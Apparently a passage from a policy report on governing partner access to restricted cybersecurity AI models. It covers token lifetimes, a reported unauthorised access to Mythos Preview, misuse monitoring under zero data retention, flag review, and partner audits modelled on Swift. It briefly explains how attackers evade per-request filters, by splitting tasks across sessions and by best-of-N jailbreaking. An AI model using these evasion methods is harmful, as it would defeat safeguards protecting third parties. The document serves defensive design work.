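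Anthropic could check some of the attested controls itself instead of relying on the partner's word. Customers set up single sign-on in Anthropic's settings pages, so Anthropic could presumably see whether a partner enforces it. It could also compare each user's email address with the partner's domain. Checks like these would catch a setting switched off after approval.

OpenAI's onboarding guide has no comparable list of attestations. It adds single sign-on as a condition at Red and the allowlist at GPT-6 Cyber, and lists neither for organisations in Blue. The guide instructs Red customers to enforce single sign-on but doesn't specify whether Red stops working if an administrator later turns it off.

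The December change will affect small users of Defense Access most. If a volunteer maintainer runs a nightly script with an API key, the script will lose programme access unless she moves it to short-lived tokens first. She may not need to buy anything, because the tokens can use an identity that GitHub already gives to automated jobs on its service.

### Week-long keys and hour-long tokens

An API key is a secret string, and anyone who has a copy can use it. Developers paste keys into configuration files, build systems and chat messages, so a company may not know how many copies exist. Every copy works until the key expires or someone revokes it.

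On 17 June 2026 Anthropic made an alternative generally available, described in its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A workload is software doing a job, such as scanning new code every night. The partner's identity system, such as Okta, Microsoft Entra or a cloud provider's, gives the workload a signed statement of what it is. The workload sends that statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the details with a rule the partner has set up. If they match, Anthropic returns a temporary token that works for one service account in one workspace. The software repeats the exchange before the token expires, so nobody has to store a lasting secret.

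The token lasts an hour by default. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets partners choose a lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours, and Anthropic's guided set-up pre-fills a value of ten minutes. To prevent a token from long outliving the identity behind it, its lifetime is also limited to twice the time remaining on the signed statement, or 60 seconds if that is longer. If the statement has five minutes left, a token set to last an hour will last at most ten minutes.

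If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any point in its lifetime, the thief will on average have half that lifetime left to use it. A stolen seven-day key therefore works for another 3.5 days on average, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes, which is 168 times shorter.

Whether the difference matters depends on how long the thief needs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's simulated company network took 15.4 hours, which is a rough estimate of how long a serious attack takes. The chance that a stolen credential will stay valid for at least that long is 1 − 15.4 ÷ L, where L is the credential's total lifetime in hours, or zero if L is less than 15.4.

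| Credential | Average time left after theft | Chance of at least 15.4 hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day key | 3.5 days | 91% |
| 24-hour token | 12 hours | 36% |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 0% |
| Ten-minute token | 5 minutes | 0% |

These figures assume that nobody notices the theft and revokes the credential early. They also assume that the theft happens at a random point in the credential's life, which may not be true of real thefts. If an engineer creates a key and accidentally posts it publicly the same afternoon, the thief can use it for nearly the full seven days. Half an hour is also long enough to ask the model for an exploit, which the thief still has after the token expires.

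Short token lifetimes give much less protection when an intruder controls the partner's machine, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens as the real workload does. The partner's identity system also becomes a target, because anyone who can make it issue false statements can obtain valid tokens. A loose matching rule can also give unrelated programs access. If a bank's rule accepts any job from its cloud account, rather than only the red team's job, hundreds of other programs could qualify for tokens.

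A partner could set up tokens and believe it had switched to them while its programs kept using an old API key. Anthropic warns that its software silently uses an API key in preference to a token whenever it finds one. Anthropic's setup instructions end with deleting the key, and a partner should check that somebody did so. Turning keys off for the whole workspace, as the Console requires in the higher tiers, removes the problem.

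Tokens also provide better evidence of who used the model. If each workload has its own service account, the audit log shows which workload requested a token and sent the request, whereas a shared key's log shows only that somebody used the key. The audit log still doesn't identify the person who started the job.

### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

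The group reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also used information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported only that the contractor's employee appeared to have been involved at least in part. Bloomberg's source said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models and had avoided cyberattacks, reportedly to escape detection.

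Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment or on its own systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. The access therefore seems to have come through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing partner, so stricter vetting of partners would not have prevented it.

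As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have published the result of its investigation. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. The trade publication VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. It is also unclear whether Anthropic knew about the access before journalists asked about it, two weeks after it began.

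In June, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeated a Semafor report about a different model, Mythos 5. An unnamed source had claimed that the White House restricted exports partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using the model. The claim is unconfirmed and gives no reason to think the forum group was connected to China. Lindner had already told Quiroz-Gutierrez in April that China must have breached Mythos if a random forum could, but that was his inference.

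If the reported account is right, the most useful control would have been to set permissions for each account and each model. A contractor's login would then have opened only the models assigned to that contractor, even if the person using it knew where to find others. A developer should assume that outsiders will learn a model's name and location. An allowlist or a check on the user's device might also have stopped people connecting from their own computers, though it is unclear from the reports how they connected. Phishing-resistant login would have made little difference if the employee shared the access willingly, which is also unknown.

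Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. His criticism fits the attested controls, which depend on people continuing to follow a rule, better than it fits a service that checks every request against a list of approved accounts. The Next Web's more specific explanation is that the group exploited the gap between the controls on Anthropic's own systems and those of a vendor that held access credentials. Anthropic publishes its tier rules for partners but not the equivalent rules for vendors who evaluate its models. A developer could close part of that gap by entering each vendor in the partner register, with named users, permitted models and an end date.

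### One partner with many accounts

A large partner usually has more than one account to close. Anthropic offers its programme directly, through cloud providers, and through other companies' platforms that run on Claude. OpenAI offers Daybreak through its own service and Amazon's Bedrock. When applying to Anthropic's programme, a partner can link up to ten Google projects or Amazon accounts, and it can add more cloud accounts after approval without a new application. A complete register entry may therefore be out of date two months later.

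The bank from the earlier example might have these accounts. The last column shows where the documented switches are, except for Bedrock, where OpenAI's guide only refers customers to Amazon.

| Route | The bank's accounts | Where to turn off access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | One organisation, used by 32 analysts | The custom role that carries the grant |
| Claude Console | One organisation, with a workspace for eight testers | The workspace's access switch |
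| Claude through Amazon's cloud | One account | The linked account in Anthropic's Verification Portal |
| Claude through Google's cloud | Two projects | Each linked project in the same portal |
| A security vendor's platform built on Claude | One enrolled account | The platform's entry in the portal |
| OpenAI directly | One ChatGPT workspace and one API project | The workspace role and, separately, the project setting |
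| OpenAI through Amazon Bedrock | One account | No public removal steps |

Anthropic's portal ties the cloud accounts to one verified organisation, so if the developer withdraws the bank's approval there, the change should reach every linked account. But an account that a subsidiary opened under its own application could stay active. OpenAI's settings for workspaces and API projects are independent, so turning off access to one leaves access to the other on.

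Old accounts are easy to miss when a customer moves its work to a different project. OpenAI tells customers who do this to check whether the old set-up should be removed, and to treat the new one as not ready while a removal is pending. The developer should also check approval at every request, not only when it issues a token. Otherwise a 24-hour token could keep working for most of a day after a suspension.

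Cutting off every user is much easier than cutting off a chosen group. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received the US government directive that led it to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreign nationals, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anthropic's account records lacked users' nationalities, and it had no reliable way to verify them in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. Even approved defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. A timeline in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that a set of trusted partners regained access to it on 26 June and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

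A developer can find such gaps by rehearsing a suspension. It could set up a test organisation with an account on every access route, withdraw the organisation's approval, and send a harmless request through each account every minute until all of them fail. If requests through the Console fail after two minutes but requests through a cloud project still work for 40, suspending a partner takes 40 minutes, and the developer should plan for a misuser having that long.

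## Monitoring use without reading every partner's secrets

If a tester at Harrow Lane signs in properly and points the model at the wrong company's server, the request passes all six account checks. Somebody has to examine the work itself to notice the problem, but the records of that work contain information Harrow Lane has promised its clients it will keep secret.

### What each kind of record reveals

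| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | Secrets it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account metadata | Which credential sent a request, when, from which address and how large it was | The subject of the work | That a partner is dealing with an emergency |
| Prompts and outputs | The task, the code and the model's answer | Whether the target's owner agreed | Source code, client names, unfixed flaws |
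| Tool actions | Commands the model issued, files it opened, addresses it contacted | What a saved script does later | Network layouts, passwords in command results |
| Patterns across sessions and accounts | Repeated attempts, divided tasks, sudden changes in how someone uses a key | The reason for the pattern | How a partner organises its security work |

Metadata is the least intrusive of these records, and it is often enough to detect a stolen key. For example, a key previously used only during office hours in Leeds might suddenly be used all night from another country. But metadata can still reveal a secret. If a bank's security workspace sends 50 times its usual traffic at 2 am on a Sunday, anyone with the metadata can guess that the bank is under attack.

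When the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps, how much of its tool use the developer can record depends on where the tools run. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its code execution tool runs in containers whose data Anthropic keeps for up to 30 days, while its bash tool, which issues commands to a computer, runs in the customer's own environment. Anthropic therefore receives only the bash command the model proposes and whatever result the customer's software sends back. If the model writes an attack script and a tester runs it by hand a week later, the developer's records will include the script but not the attack.

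### Why checking one request at a time misses split work

Under the original form of zero data retention, automated filters check each request on its own. A request usually includes the conversation so far, so the filter can take earlier messages into account. An attacker can get round this by starting a new conversation for each part of the job.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another, the same user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might routinely ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

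Repetition causes a similar problem. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one variation in 500, and each attempt is independent. After 500 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%. A filter that checks each request separately misses the one that gets through, but a monitor that compares requests could detect the attack from the hundreds of near-identical failures.

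Real attacks have spread across sessions too. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation, documented by Anthropic in September, against roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Linking sessions requires someone to store information about them. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their customers argued over who should hold that information.

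### The dispute over 30 days of data

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for prompts and outputs on its Covered Models, the Mythos and Fable families, on every platform that offers them. The change affected organisations that previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It may keep flagged data for up to two years.

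Many regulated customers accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out their objections. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to tell their own customers about a new data vendor and update contracts. Many also work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff, unlike Anthropic's reviewers, had the training and clearance to review flags involving such material.

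In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system would look for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

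Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from large US banks. It also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. For nearly three months, neither the 30-day store nor its replacement covered those customers, only weeks after Anthropic had called retention essential. Anthropic made this concession for the public Fable models and did not mention Mythos.

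Anthropic opened the new system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works through Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper at the same time. As of early December, it appears to have published neither the paper nor an announcement of a general launch. The Next Web noted in August that, without the paper, outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reported in late November that OpenAI was also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its computers processed them. Any monitoring would then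 have to run inside the sealed environment where the prompts are processed.

### Where the data sit and who receives a flag

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on some routes | In the customer's own cloud storage | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted at OpenAI |
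| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What runs automatically | Analysis across many requests | Scans of the stored data for patterns | Scans of related interactions for patterns |
| Who receives a flag | The provider's reviewers | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
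| Who may read the text | A small set of approved reviewers, plus the customer | The customer's staff; nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's staff; OpenAI only if the customer shares it |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Previewed and tested; no general launch announced |

A customer that holds the encryption keys can decide who can decrypt its data, but the monitoring software still has to read the text to scan it. Metz reports that, under Anthropic's system, the cloud service runs Anthropic software that performs occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not said how far back its rolling window extends. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far apart an attacker would need to space the steps of an attack to avoid detection.

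A customer also has to trust that only the software reads the data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data even while a program works on it. The hardware can also produce a signed report of which program is running, a technical check called remote attestation. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward because the customer has approved one program and must then decide whether to trust a different one.

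When Anthropic's system finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that the case lists the category of harm, its status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, which the customer's security team then reviews. The case contains no prompts or responses. But according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, the stored safety records are in a sealed format that even the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The two accounts are consistent if the customer keeps its own readable logs and uses the ID numbers to find the conversations. A partner should test whether this works before relying on it, because a reviewer cannot judge a flagged conversation without the transcript.

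The arrangement also does not cover some features. Anthropic's batch service and managed agents will not run under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so nobody can use them by accident. Files uploaded through the separate Files API are riskier, since Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block excluded features. A bank engineer could upload a confidential network map, believing it would stay in the bank's storage, and Anthropic would keep the file until someone deleted it or it reached its set expiry date.

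Access through cloud providers splits the evidence further. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption, and its own staff can review flagged material if necessary. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic. It does not share the retained text with Anthropic or OpenAI. A user who split a job between a bank's Anthropic account and its Bedrock account would therefore leave part of the evidence with Anthropic and part with Amazon.

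Google and Anthropic have published conflicting accounts of where customer data goes on Google's cloud. Google tells customers that they must share data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic describes retained data on Google's Agent Platform as staying in Google's environment. A partner should ask both companies to state in writing where the data goes before it sends a client's code through Google's cloud.

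For restricted models, the biggest open question is which partners may use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 among the models that eligible organisations can use under this system, and the payments company FIS, a Glasswing member, said it would use the system to send flags directly to its own security team. But the system switches off human review by Anthropic's staff, and the verification programme depends on that review. Neither the September announcement nor the retention page explains how the system and the programme work together at each access tier.

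### A thousand flags for nine real cases

Most flags will be false, even if the monitor is very good. Suppose a developer's partners together run one million sessions in a month, and ten of them are misuse. A monitor that flags 90% of the misuse and only 0.1% of the legitimate sessions would flag nine cases of misuse and about 1,000 legitimate sessions.

It catches nine of the ten real cases. It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 legitimate sessions, which is about 1,000. So the reviewers receive about 1,009 flags:

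share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is real. If each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of one person's time. Raising detection to 100% would catch only one more real case. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 109 flags, of which 8% would be real.

The developer can also reduce the number of flags to review by comparing each one with the partner's approved scope, the list of people, systems and dates that the system owners have agreed to. A flag for an exploit against a client's server looks much less worrying if the server is on the list, the tester is named and the test is booked for that week. Suppose this comparison clears 950 of the 1,000 false alarms but also wrongly clears one real case, because the tester had typed an approved client's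 name into the prompt. The reviewers now have 58 flags, eight of them real.

Linking related sessions helps again. Suppose the ten misuse sessions came from two campaigns of five sessions each, one by a thief with a stolen key and one by a dishonest tester. When software groups the 58 flags by credential and target, the eight correct flags form two groups of four. Of the 50 false alarms, 30 stand alone and 20 form four groups of five because some test scripts keep triggering the monitor.

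| Stage | What reviewers read first | Real cases among them | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,009 flags | 9 sessions | 0.9% |
| After comparison with approved scope | 58 flags | 8 sessions | 14% |
| After linking, for groups of three or more | 6 groups | 2 campaigns | 33% |

The reviewers could also find the session that the monitor missed and the one that the scope comparison wrongly cleared by checking the histories of the accounts in the two real groups. They should still read the 30 single flags, but can do so after the groups.

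These numbers are invented, and a real programme might do much better or worse. Neither company's announcement of its new system gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI's 80.6% for its GPT-5.6 monitoring came from difficult test examples, so it cannot show how a monitor would perform on a month of partners' ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests on a public model than before, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities. Even if false alarms in the example fell by the same proportion, reviewers would still face 400 of them alongside nine real cases.

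The scope comparison requires a list of Harrow Lane's clients and their servers, which is confidential. Rather than share the list, the partner could load it into the monitoring software in its own cloud, and the software could report only whether the target matched. The partner should enter each permission before the test begins, with a date it cannot change afterwards, so that nobody can add an unauthorised server after a flag arrives.

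### When the partner judges its own conduct

There is a good case for letting partners review their own flags. Prompts to a restricted model may describe serious flaws that nobody has fixed. If the developer stored readable prompts from 200 partners, a thief who broke in could learn how to attack all of them. Some partners also compete with the developer or hold information they cannot legally show it. A partner's staff can often settle a flag faster than an outsider could, because they can ask the tester in person what happened.

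If someone steals a partner's key, the partner wants to stop the misuse as much as the developer does, and it may recognise the strange requests sooner. But if the partner's own employee has attacked a third party's server, the firm could lose its access, its client and its reputation by reporting it honestly. In a firm as small as Harrow Lane, the reviewer may be a friend of the tester or may have run the session.

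An honest partner can also fail. If the 1,009 flags in the example were split evenly among 200 partners, each would receive about five in the month. If each campaign used one partner's account, 198 partners would see only false alarms. A reviewer who closed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that reviewing flags was a waste of effort.

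OpenAI and Anthropic both receive alerts, and OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act. But neither company can read the underlying text to check the partner's explanation. Gogia told CBINEWS that under OpenAI's design, the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He added that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

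The developer could also act on the alert alone, but it might then suspend an innocent partner during an emergency. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI says customers can appeal a decision and share relevant information. A bank might not be able to do this if the law forbids it to share the conversation that would clear it.

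#### A duty to answer flags

Abdullahi reports that Anthropic's customers should review a Safety Case and respond within seven calendar days. Amazon may ask a customer about suspicious use and suspend access if it gets no reply. However, AWS sends these questions to the email address on the account, which may belong to someone who has left the company. A restricted model programme should instead send such questions to the security lead and deputy in the partner register.

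Seven days is a reasonable deadline for a partner to explain an odd pattern of questions, but much too long when an attack is in progress. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's test, an attacker could complete ten break-ins in a row before the reply was due. For severe flags, the developer could ask for a first answer within four hours and, until it arrives, pause only the account involved, not the partner's entire access.

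The partner's answer to a flag should also include details the developer can check later. An answer that says only "Reviewed, no issue" is worthless as evidence. The partner should name the reviewer, who should be neither the flagged user nor that person's manager, and give the reference number and date of the permission that covered the work. It can leave out the client's name. With these details, an audit can test whether partners take their flags seriously, and the developer has a specific statement to hold the partner to if the answer later proves false.

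#### Small signals for the developer

Companies already share some signals that reveal little about the work. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed Amazon to share classifier metrics with model developers without the text. Google may turn prompts and responses from its own restricted model into anonymised "shingles". The term usually means short, overlapping pieces of text, which software can compare to find repeated use.

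For a restricted model, a signal could list the type of harm, its severity, the account, the time, the number of linked sessions and whether the target matched the approved scope. A developer that received these signals from every partner could spot patterns that no single partner could see. If three partners each had one puzzling flag on the same night, all involving the same unusual technique, the developer could warn them that one thief might hold keys to all their accounts. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether its scans can link activity across different customers' storage, so the developer may need these signals to do so.

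The signals will not show whether a partner is honest. Real cases are so rare that a partner that gets five flags a month and closes them all as false alarms for a year is probably right. The partner also controls the storage and the keys, so it might delete the records or lock the software out. The developer should treat a missing signal as a reason to stop restricted access. Anthropic already does something similar on its own service, where a request to Fable 5 fails if the customer's settings do not meet the retention requirement. The partner could also turn on the write-once settings that large cloud services offer, which prevent anybody from deleting a record before a set date.

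#### An independent reviewer

An independent reviewer could read partner material that the developer is not allowed to see. The developer and partner would choose the reviewer in advance. It could be a security firm that competes with neither of them, or a lawyer with technical help if the material is legally privileged. The reviewer would read the text that triggered a severe flag in the partner's own environment and compare it with the permission. The developer would receive only the conclusion and a short reason, such as "the target was outside the written scope".

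This would be slow and expensive for 1,009 flags but manageable for six groups. It would also let one more person learn the partner's secrets, and whoever pays the reviewer may influence the result. To reduce that influence, the developer could pay reviewers from a common fund and assign them in rotation, while letting a partner reject any reviewer who has a conflict of interest.

A partner with Defense Access could reasonably review its own flags if it answers on time, because the model still refuses much of the most dangerous work. At Red Team Access and above, an independent reviewer should read any severe flag that involves a target outside the approved scope. Harrow Lane would need an independent reviewer for almost any serious flag, because none of its staff are far enough removed from the testers to judge them.

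## Auditing dozens of partners

A reviewer who reads severe flags sees only the sessions that a monitor flagged. A missing background check never raises a flag, so the developer could review every alert about Harrow Lane for a year and still not know whether the firm had vetted its testers. Somebody has to examine the evidence of vetting to find out. The programme pages of Anthropic and OpenAI describe no audits of partners, so any audit procedure is a proposal. The best precedent comes from banking, where the payment network Swift has held thousands of independent institutions to common security rules for ten years.

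### What each kind of check proves

The table lists forms of assurance from weakest to strongest, judged by how hard it would be for a partner to pass if the control were not working. The staff times are rough guesses for a partner with about 15 users.

| Form of assurance | What it proves | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Somebody at the partner put their name to a claim | An hour | The signer may be mistaken or lying |
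| Certificate | An outside body examined a security system within a stated scope | Almost nothing for the developer | The team using the model may work outside that scope |
| Automated check of settings | A setting has the required value now | Several weeks of engineering, then very little per partner | Anything without a setting, such as background checks |
| Review of records | The control operated on the dates in the records | Two or three days | Work that nobody recorded, and records that somebody wrote afterwards |
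| Live test | The control holds when someone tries to get past it | One or two days, with some disruption | Every other control, and every other day |
| Independent inspection | Records, settings and daily practice agree, in the view of an outsider | One or two weeks | Staff may behave better while an inspector is there |

Suppose a rule requires every tester to sign in with a hardware security key. An attestation shows that the security lead believes testers do this, and a certificate shows that the company had a policy on signing in. An automated check can confirm that a password alone won't open the account, and sign-in records can show that this was true all year. In a live test, the auditor tries to get in without a key. None of these would reveal that the firm's four testers share one key. An inspector might discover this by asking each tester to produce their own.

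A weaker check is sometimes a better use of the audit budget than the strongest one. An automated check is narrow, but it covers every partner every day, so it would catch a setting that somebody switched off the week after an inspection. A live test of a single control can also give better evidence about that control than an inspection. A developer with dozens of partners should probably automate whatever it can, review the records of a sample each year, and save inspections for partners in the highest tiers and those whose records are inconsistent.

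### How Swift moved from promises to assessors

In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from an account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York, according to Firstpost's *SWIFT official reveals that hackers continue to target its bank messaging system* (2017). They had attacked the bank's own computers, which it used to send payment instructions over Swift. AI developers now have the same problem Swift had. Swift ran the network, but the weak computers belonged to its customers, and Euromoney's *Swift measures highlight external bank cyber vulnerabilities* noted that Swift could not police each institution's protections.

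Swift launched its Customer Security Programme that year and published a set of controls in March 2017, according to Swift's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019). There were 27 controls at the start, 16 of them mandatory. By 2021 there were 31, 22 of them mandatory, according to Schellman's *A Guide to SWIFT Cybersecurity Assessments*. Swift usually announced changes mid-year and gave customers up to 18 months to plan, pay for and install them.

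At first Swift relied on attestations. Its *Enhancing security; increasing transparency* told every user to submit one by the end of December 2017. From January 2018, Swift could report users that had not submitted one. It could report banks to their supervisors, and users without a supervisor, such as ordinary companies, to the institutions they exchanged messages with.

From 2021 a user also needed an independent assessment to support its attestation. Swift still accepted an attestation without one but counted the user as non-compliant, according to its *Independent assessment*. The assessor could be an outside firm or a separate department of the same bank, such as internal audit. Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) stressed that the assessment was "not an audit" and so took less time and money than an audit would. In the first year, more than 94% of the customers that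 attested also submitted an assessment.

In an interview for The Payments Association's *Staying apace with Swift’s Customer Security Programme*, Jon Anderson of the assessment firm Schellman described a tougher check, in which Swift orders and pays for a surprise on-site assessment. Swift may also disconnect a user from the network, according to a brochure from the consultancy EY. Neither Anderson nor EY gives figures for how often Swift has taken either step.

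Much of the pressure on banks comes from other banks, which can ask to see a counterparty's attestation. In Swift's *Unlocking the value of your counterparties’ CSP attestation data*, Tony Valente of Lloyds Bank says Lloyds will not take on a new counterparty that misses any mandatory control, though he found existing relationships harder. Victor Abiola of Standard Bank said that in some countries a bank may have only one possible partner, and can then do little but help it improve. Some failures were clerical. Deutsche Bank found counterparties that had completed the form but left it saved as a draft.

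The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) reports that supervisors used attestation data less than Swift's overseers expected, partly because several authorities may share responsibility for one country's banks. A developer that sends audit reports to a government agency should first find out whether anyone there is responsible for reading them.

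### Did Swift's programme work?

At the end of 2023, 86% of Swift's customers had a valid attestation, and 84% reported complying with every mandatory control, according to the National Bank of Belgium. An independent assessor had supported 93% of users, about half of whom used an internal department. Swift also told the central banks that oversee it that, since the beginning of 2021, no customer had reported a fraudulent message going out over the network.

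That is an impressive record after 2016, but the assessments can't account for all of it. The quiet period began in January 2021, but Swift didn't launch the assessment rules until the middle of that year, and the first deadline was at the end of the year. Swift had also introduced other defences, including a service that screens payments for unusual patterns and a daily report that helps banks spot messages they didn't mean to send. Swift said in 2019 that it and its security partners were already catching most attacks while the intruders were still preparing. Nobody has compared similar banks with and without the programme, and the figure of zero depends on customers reporting their own incidents to Swift.

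The programme also had a gap in its coverage. In 2021, the 89% of customers that attested sent more than 99% of Swift's traffic, so the other 11% were mostly small. Yet every institution targeted in the attacks that Swift described in 2019 was a smaller bank. Each customer is a possible way in, so measuring coverage by traffic made the programme look more complete than it was. A developer could make the same mistake by reporting that audited partners account for 95% of its restricted traffic. A volunteer maintainer sends few requests, but a thief who steals her account can send as many as the usage limits allow.

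The quality of the assessments also varied. The National Bank of Belgium mentions inconsistent work by assessors, assessments that grew beyond their intended scope, and cost overruns. Swift responded in 2023 with a certificate for assessors, which remains optional.

I think the fairest reading is that common rules, repeated checks and visible results probably helped.

 Swift's figures can't show how much of the improvement came from making the assessments independent.

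### Where the comparison fails

Swift's controls mainly protect a bank from theft by outsiders, so answering honestly serves the bank's interest. But access limits also restrict the partner's own staff. A testing firm that has been using the model for unapproved client work would lose income by admitting it.

A fraudulent payment also costs somebody money, and that person will usually complain. The owner of a server that a tester has broken into may never notice, or may never learn which model the tester used. A developer that reported no incidents for three years would therefore have much weaker evidence of success than Swift has.

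Most banks answer to a regulator, but a four-person testing firm or a volunteer does not. For the firm, the nearest substitute may be its clients. If the contract allowed it, the developer could show the date and result of Harrow Lane's last audit to a bank that was about to hire the firm, much as Swift's users see one another's attestations.

Swift's timetable would be too slow, because a partner given 18 months to install a control might not finish until after other companies had comparable models.

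The developer's job is easier than Swift's in two ways. Swift would find it hard to carry out a threat to disconnect a bank, because that could halt the bank's international payments, but a partner that loses a restricted model can keep working with ordinary ones. Swift also has about 11,800 users, so it had to leave most of the checking to others, while a developer with 60 partners, or even 200, can choose the auditors and read the reports itself.

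### An audit, step by step

| Step | Documents and logs |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose partners by risk and by lot | Partner register, flag history, dated record of the draw |
| 2. Compare the approved list with actual users | Approved team list, the developer's sign-in log, the partner's staff and contractor lists |
| 3. Trace sampled sessions to written authorisations | The developer's list of session numbers, readable transcripts, permission letters, dated rulings |
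| 4. Test removal of access | Staff departure dates, the partner's account-closure log, the developer's request log |
| 5. Interview users | Approved team list, the partner's written procedures, interview notes |
| 6. Record findings | The version of the rule in force, copies of the evidence, the partner's reply |
| 7. Check repairs | Repair plan, records dated after the repair, results of a second test |

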